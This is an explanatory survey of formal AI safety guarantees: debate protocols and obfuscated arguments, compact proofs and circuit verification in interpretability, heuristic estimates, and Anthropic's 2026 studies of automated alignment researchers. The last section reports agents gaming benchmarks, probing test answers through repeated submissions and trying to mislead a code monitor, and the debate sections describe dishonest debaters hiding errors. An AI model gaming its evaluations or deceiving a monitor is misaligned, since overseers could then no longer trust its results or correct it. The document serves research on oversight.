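Google DeepMind has published a Lean proof of this theorem, Theorem 6.2 in the paper. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. The paper's limit on the judge's total running time therefore still relies on the written proof. The Lean version is slightly stronger in one respect, because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate.

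The constants also differ, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Irving calls the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". He formalized the theorem largely to learn the current version of Lean.

In the code, Alice proposes a probability and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, the code calls the verifier, Vera. The oracle can be any function that assigns a probability of yes to each question. Lean confirms that the guarantee holds for every such function that meets the theorem's conditions, but the proof doesn't cover whether people behave like such a function.

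### Flaws that nobody can find

In these protocols, A has to write out every step of its argument, which is impossible if the argument is too long. In a recursive debate, A splits the claim into a few subclaims, B disputes one, and A splits that one further. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value, and the debate narrows to which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up.

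A dishonest debater can exploit this format. Christiano and Beth Barnes tested debate with human judges and debaters, and in 2020 they reported that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post). They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose A claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 92, so A splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into nine ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The last claim is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97, and B can easily find the error. If A makes the same argument about a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test still shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters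 know that one of A's claims is false but not which one, so B has to guess and will probably choose a true one.

### Betting on probabilities

Prover-estimator debate changes B's job so that B no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has four steps:

1. A, the prover, splits the disputed claim into q subclaims.
2. B, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
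3. A picks one subclaim and bets that B's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. B's estimates in the next round, or a human judgement in the last round, settle the bet.

Suppose A makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A bets that 90% is too low for one of them, A gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average gain from betting that 90% is too high is also zero, so A gains nothing on average from obfuscation. If A could tell which subclaim was false, B could find out too, because the theorem lets B run A's strategy as part of its own.

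This creates a difficulty for an honest A. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but B falsely insists that one is wrong, says it can't tell which, and so gives each a 90% probability. A can bet that 90% is too low, but wins only 0.1, because B is only slightly wrong about each subclaim even though it has denied a true conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be right, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. Two of the 8 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If B picks those two at random, each of the 8 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, and A can win 0.25 by betting on any of them.

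The theorem also requires *provability*, which means that A can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. When both conditions hold, an honest A earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over a debate with d rounds of splitting, whatever B does. Without either condition, if A gives the right final answer on a fraction a of the questions, there is still a strategy for B that limits A's average reward to

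a/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes if B does enough computation. A failure of stability or provability can therefore stop an honest A from winning, but it doesn't make lying pay. One can make an argument more stable by taking a vote over several pieces of evidence for each claim, but then the safety guarantee also requires the evidence to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

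These conditions are demanding in practice. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a target of at least 95% correct answers, the equilibrium theorem requires stability and provability each to hold on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions. The paper describes B's effort as comparable to A's, but its upper limit on B's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 69 billion for q = 12 subclaims. A trained model might need far less computation than this limit.

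The paper's acknowledgements thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### What the proofs take for granted

The theorem for noisy judgement treats the probability that people answer yes as a fixed property of each question. It also assumes that honest debaters can estimate that probability accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate AI systems' abilities. Most importantly, it treats human judgement as the standard of correctness. If nearly all raters share a mistaken belief about what makes a study flawed, an honest debater will defend the mistaken answer, and this will count as a success under the theorem. Lean can't detect this problem because it lies in how well the formal statement matches the intended claim.

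A low average error rate among raters may not help, because a dishonest debater can choose where to lie. If raters are reliably wrong about 1 step in 1,000, a 10,000-step argument contains about ten steps where they would accept a false claim. Researchers can measure how often raters err on steps with known answers, but this statistical result may not apply to the steps a debater would choose to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which computations debate can verify when the oracle sometimes gives wrong answers.

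The prover-estimator guarantee also depends on training getting close to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which A commits to a strategy, B responds almost as well as possible, and A has chosen its strategy with that response in mind. The proof constructs a good strategy for B with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the hard questions debate is meant for. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for B exists, but not that training will find it. The paper recommends updating B several times for each update to A.

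### An experiment with AI judges

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a simpler form of debate on 28 programming, mathematics and puzzle questions. The main debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a weaker model. The researchers imitated training by sampling many answers and favouring those the judge scored highest. They did the same with the critic, favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score.

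Without a critic, selecting programming answers this way raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic countered this effect on the programming and mathematics questions. Letting the first model reply to the critic in a further round raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on mathematics.

Strengthening the critic did not clearly change accuracy. This is relevant to the equilibrium assumption, which requires B to be close to the best possible opponent. But the error margins were wide, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that the questions may have been too easy or the selection too weak for a better critic to matter. The researchers didn't update any model's weights, use human judges or have the debaters split claims into subclaims.

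The experimenters turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critic would often name several flaws that weren't there before it found a real one, and by then the judge distrusted it. The critic's earlier mistakes can't affect the oracle in the 2023 theorem, because the oracle's answer depends only on the disputed step and the earlier results that step uses. A developer who wanted to rely on that theorem would have to show human raters only the same information.

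## Explanations of what a neural network computes

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it has learned. They usually conclude that a particular part of the network does a particular job, like the claim in the invented abstract about a circuit for closing brackets. Some researchers hope that such results will eventually support proofs about how a network behaves on untested inputs.

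### The missing specification

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "where", which is a circuit, and a "what", which is an algorithm together with a mapping between activity in the circuit and the algorithm's variables. Both parts have precise tests. Researchers test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network, as in the bracket example. They test an algorithm by changing one of its variables, making the corresponding change inside the network, and checking whether the two still give the same output.

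Méloux and colleagues applied these tests to networks small enough that they could try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They also tested two algorithms, one that checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another that checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both passed the intervention test perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to map them onto neurons.

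A program can confirm that an explanation passes a test, but incompatible explanations may pass the same test. Stricter tests might leave only one. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Researchers would have to settle whether an explanation must be unique before they could agree on a specification.

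### A network that finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures how much an explanation of a network helps prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain number. That claim has a specification, so the paper does not have to define a good explanation directly.

Their test case is a task called Max-of-K, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The network is a very small transformer (the design behind most language models), with one layer and one attention head. The attention head gives each number a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network then combines information about the numbers in proportion to their weights and produces a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The team trained 151 copies from different random seeds, with an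 average accuracy of 99.92%.

One copy was examined closely, and the others were then confirmed to work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, the head gives about 77% of the weight to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score. The output depends only slightly on the order of the numbers and on a shortcut that carries the last number past the attention head to the output.

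### Proofs with and without the explanation

Each proof consists of a program and a written argument. The program reads the network's weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The argument shows that, whatever the weights, this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The program is therefore a sound verifier, and the explanation can serve as its certificate. If the explanation is wrong, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it will still be true. The trusted base includes the written argument, which no proof assistant has checked.

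The simplest proof uses no explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This takes a minute or so, Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 interview. The paper's estimate is about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. That looks high for such a small network, because one run takes roughly 65,000 operations, or about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) for all the inputs.

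Brute force soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With twenty numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

Another proof needs much less computation because it uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. In the example, 12 and 7 should not affect the output. A mixture of 12s and 7s can't move the output further from 50 than the worse of the two could by itself. The proof therefore needs to check only simpler inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and copies of one other value. It also assumes the worst-case order. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

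The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 that need less computation, which they call sub-cubic. The sub-cubic proofs save work by studying parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about how they combine. This can be too pessimistic, as with the input 50, 49, 49, 49. The largest number gets only about 53% of the weight, so on the paper's average figures, the attention head puts 50 about 1.5 points ahead of 49. The shortcut typically raises or lowers each score by about 2.5 points. The cubic proof calculates the shortcut's effect when the last number is 49, and may show that it does no harm. A sub-cubic proof uses the worst effect across all possible last numbers for every input, so it may have to count this one as a possible error.

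The following table gives average bounds for the 151 networks, using the lower estimate for brute force. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe a network's behaviour fully if the structure assumed in the proof were correct.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (a billion) |
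| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² (4,000) |

Testing the network on 500 random inputs would take about as much computation as even the cubic proof and give a better estimate of accuracy. If the network got them all right, standard statistics would give 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.4%. A proof has an advantage when rare failures matter, because a random sample will probably miss them. Gross told Filan that the same proofs could give more weight to particular groups of inputs, although the bounds might be much worse. He also said that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way of grading explanations.

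### How a proof grades an explanation

A better explanation can improve the bound without extra computation. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 points when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. A proof that adds the minimum of each part gets 0, because it combines the even case of one part with the odd case of the other. If researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number, they can include its average effect in the calculation for the first part and recover the 10. This is the averaging trick in the table, which raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

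The explanation also fits some of the 151 networks better than others, so they can be compared while the proof stays the same. According to the explanation, attention depends only on a number's size. If this were exactly true, the table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers would consist of a single pattern. In practice, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the ratio varies between networks. Networks with a higher ratio tend to have a higher proved accuracy. For one type of proof, the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in proved accuracy.

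*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of grading to a disagreement between two earlier papers, which had proposed different algorithms to explain the same kind of network. The network learns to combine permutations. For example, given two reorderings of five objects, it predicts the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 such reorderings, so brute force has to check 14,400 pairs.

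Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed and used it to write a proof. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for the networks where the bound is high. Where the bound is low, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the proof too crude to benefit from it. The same applies to the earlier explanations, since someone might find a better way to turn them into proofs.

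*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of mechanistic explanations from any source. But so far researchers have written these proofs by hand, for one-layer networks that do small mathematical tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

### Structureless noise

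Even a correct explanation leaves something out. In the Max-of-K network, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Once the researchers remove the main pattern from each matrix, the remainder looks almost random and has little effect on the output. A proof that avoids multiplying the matrices has to bound the combined effect of the four remainders. If it assumes that they reinforce one another as much as possible, the bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of the proofs that require the least compute fail completely for this reason.

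Gross and colleagues call this problem structureless noise, and it grows quickly as a network gets deeper. Suppose a layer adds up 1,000 numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total is typically about 32 away from zero, because most of the numbers cancel, but it could be 1,000. With four such layers in a row, the worst case is about a million times the typical case. A proof could rule out the worst case if it included a reason why the numbers cancel, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short reason.

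For Max-of-K, Gross and his colleagues could multiply out the matrices and measure the error. Larger networks have non-linear operations, such as ReLU, between the matrices. Gross explained to Filan that a proof would then have to consider all the ways these operations could interact, which could take as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross has suggested training networks further to remove the noise. This would work only for noise that serves no purpose, and activity that is noise for one task may be useful for another. If the activity is useful, the network would need a more orderly arrangement that can be checked with little computation. Random arrangements can take far more. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this for a million directions means comparing about 500 billion pairs.

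He is also trying to produce most of a proof automatically with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to express the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. The proof would assume that the features describe the model correctly, then bound the error by checking how strongly each pair of features interacts. The number of model runs needed to check every pair is roughly the square of the number of features, so a million features would need about a trillion runs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses this idea to measure such interactions, but doesn't yet give a formal proof for the attention circuit it analyses.

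### Verification over a small region

Worst-case reasoning is easier when it covers fewer inputs, as in ordinary *neural-network verification*. The user specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Typically, the region contains an image and all versions of it with each pixel changed by at most a small amount, and the forbidden outputs are those that would change the image's label.

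Verifiers start with the range of possible inputs and calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input, x, between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes x − 0.5, another computes 0.5 − x, and both replace negative results with zero. The output is their sum. Each neuron can reach 0.1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 0.2. But the two neurons can't both be positive for the same x. If the verifier considers x above 0.5 and x below 0.5 separately, one neuron is zero in each case and the bound falls to 0.1, which is the output's true maximum.

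Splitting cases in this way can settle any question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either zero or positive. Fifty such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. Practical verifiers therefore use approximate ranges and split cases only when those ranges don't settle the question.

This works without anyone understanding the network, but the result covers only inputs inside the region. The method is also limited to fairly small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on standard test networks that classify digits, traffic signs and other small images, and acknowledges that current techniques are still limited for state-of-the-art models. A language model has billions of weights, and it is unclear what region would contain all the texts that mean roughly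 the same thing.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to make claims about circuits more reliable. Researchers usually look for a circuit by switching off components and checking that the output barely changes on sample inputs. A circuit found this way may still fail on inputs very close to those samples.

To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues join a complete copy of the network to a copy in which every component outside the circuit has a fixed value. Both copies receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in the region. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

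| Images | Average size of circuits from samples | Circuits from samples that hold throughout the region | Average size of proved circuits | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
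| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The usual method took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, which suggests that a few missing components often cause the failures.

For inputs close to a batch of images, these proofs show where in the network a computation happens, but not what is being computed. A circuit of 19 filters can match the network without anyone knowing what the filters compute. The result also depends on the fixed values chosen for the inactive components. In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues proved that circuits still worked when the inactive components took any values they could reach over a region of inputs. On CIFAR-10, this took about 90 minutes per circuit.

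A circuit can be proved to reproduce a network's output and still contain components it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that takes inputs A and B, combines the outputs of six components by XOR, and always returns B. Component 1 returns B, components 2 and 3 each return A, components 4 and 5 each return A XOR B, and component 6 always returns 0. Components 1, 2 and 3 together return B, because the two As cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that tries one removal at a time stops there. But removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which works alone. They also identify conditions under which a step-by-step search always ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. Even that circuit may not be the smallest. Components 2 and 4 together return B and neither works without the other,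 but component 1 alone is a smaller circuit.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of layers of simple neurons, which transformers also contain. One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output for a single input. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size either.

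If someone proposes a circuit for a single input, anyone can check it by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Checking a claim that a circuit works on every input is hard, because a single failure would refute it and nobody knows an efficient way to rule out failures in general. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still.

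An easier problem, and still a useful one, is to find a circuit that works on a chosen input and has at least one component it can't do without. If a network's components are removed one by one in some order, at some point a removal must break it, because the complete network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. A researcher can find such a point among a million components with about 20 tests, by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies. The components left just before that removal form the circuit, which may also include thousands that it doesn't need.

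Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods often find circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why the circuits contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. Their results concern the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. They consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Estimates in place of proofs

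The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-K project but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, attributes this to structureless noise, because proving that something has no structure is generally very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros in the long run, although everyone expects it.

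People expect it because they treat the digits as random unless someone points out a pattern. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A *heuristic explanation* lists the structure that researchers have found and gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no more. If someone finds more structure, the estimate changes. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

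An estimate can be accurate by luck, so ARC also needs a way to score the explanation behind it. Its proposal, *surprise accounting*, adds two quantities, both measured in bits: the number of coincidences the explanation relies on, and how surprising the network's behaviour remains once the explanation is known. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit.

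ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Given this, each TRUE has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern, and the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa, so the bottom half always returns the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always returns TRUE.

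| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The score can compare different kinds of explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list may be the best available explanation. If the network uses a general rule, an explanation that includes the rule should have a lower total surprise than one that omits it. ARC hopes to find explanations for large networks by automatically adjusting the explanations to reduce total surprise while the network trains. ARC was still designing algorithms to do this when it published the post.

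In the last row of the table, the explanation amounts to a proof, but most heuristic explanations would not. If the final gate in the example were an AND, an explanation that mentioned only this gate would give an estimate that the circuit returns TRUE for a quarter of inputs. The circuit would actually never return TRUE, because its two halves always disagree. A sound verifier can't accept such an error, but a heuristic estimate stays wrong until somebody notices the pattern. The estimate also has no known error rate, unlike a statistical test, because its accuracy depends on how thoroughly people have looked for structure. This is a serious weakness if a developer has to rule out behaviour that someone deliberately hid in a network.

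Gross is less pessimistic about proofs. He told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to using them on larger networks. He also suggested that researchers could prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use random sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. He had not yet worked out what bounds this would give, even for Max-of-K.

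## Experiments by automated alignment researchers

Researchers can't yet prove much about what happens inside a large network, so they usually judge its alignment by its behaviour. They measure how often a model lies or follows a harmful instruction, change its training and measure again. AI agents can run this loop by themselves because every attempt ends in a score. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of such agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers. In both studies the agents outscored human researchers, but the scores are proxies, and the agents in the first study found many ways to exploit them.

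### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger one had 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

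The team scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered*. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

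The agents also found tricks the researchers had not foreseen. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also extracted test answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. Some trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when agents were allowed as few as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

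The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set served both to choose methods and to grade them. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

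In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on that system.

### Methods against ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of finding post-training methods (further training for a model that can already follow instructions) that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

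Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it and posted the result to a shared leaderboard.

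For each failure, Chen and colleagues used three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 43%, but it would score zero if it closed none of the third gap.

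The agents never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that used a different dataset, format or set of scenarios, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it.

| Failure | Behaviour tested | Held-out benchmark | Gap closed on the main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures | 96% |
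| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Tasks that involve using software tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 60% |
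| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under the EU's data protection law | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Games the agents hadn't used | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions | 39% |
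| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer to agree with the user | Conversations built on a false premise | 26% |

### Results on unseen tests

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved the Petri score for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals.

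A method's benchmark and Petri results can still differ widely. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest rating. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in Petri. Above about the middle of the leaderboard, higher benchmark scores may not have meant better broader behaviour, but the team audited only four methods for each of two failures.

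Using several benchmarks at once seems to be essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. On the two other benchmarks from the main study, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse. If the researchers had tested only on the held-out benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalized well.

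A model can also score well on safety by becoming less useful. The study therefore rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check rules out a collapse in those abilities, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points because each test had only 200 or 300 questions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

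### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and trained each with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

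The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Having only one attempt was especially risky because the score was a geometric mean, so an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

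The deception results suggest how much revision matters. The six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, but according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agents could test and refine this approach over many runs, while the human couldn't change the idea after seeing its results.

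A fairer contest would give people the same GPUs, leaderboard and number of attempts as the agents. It would probably be expensive, since the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Chen and colleagues instead see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

### Attempts to cheat

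After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and rated each part for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious transcript in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Some cases fall into more than one category. Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The researchers didn't report any of the 39 as a winning method.

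The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor may miss some cheating, and the study doesn't report how often it does. If the monitor caught only half the cases, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### From scores to failure rates

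The benchmark scores are the easiest part of the study to recompute, because the target models are public and Anthropic has released its code. But a recomputed score covers only the test prompts, and a developer wants to know how often the model will fail on new ones.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 independent prompts in a test. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. In general, the bound after n prompts without a failure is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects doesn't mean a treatment has none.

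A rate of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 failures in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need to run about three million prompts without a failure. The methods in the August study were nowhere near this, since even the best left 4% of the benchmark gap open.

The prompts must also be independent. If someone writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times, the model may pass or fail all 20 versions together. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 50 prompts, and the bound rises to about 6%. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues count scenarios instead of reworded versions when they decide whether a benchmark is large enough.

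Finally, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test. If the 1,000 prompts were all short questions in English, the bound doesn't cover week-long coding tasks or conversations in Thai. A model could also pass every test prompt and still misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase that wasn't in the test.

### Choosing the best of many methods

The bound also assumes that nobody used the 1,000 prompts to choose the model. Suppose agents produce 150 models, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%. Each model has a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A team that picked that model and reported a failure rate below 0.3% would be wrong.

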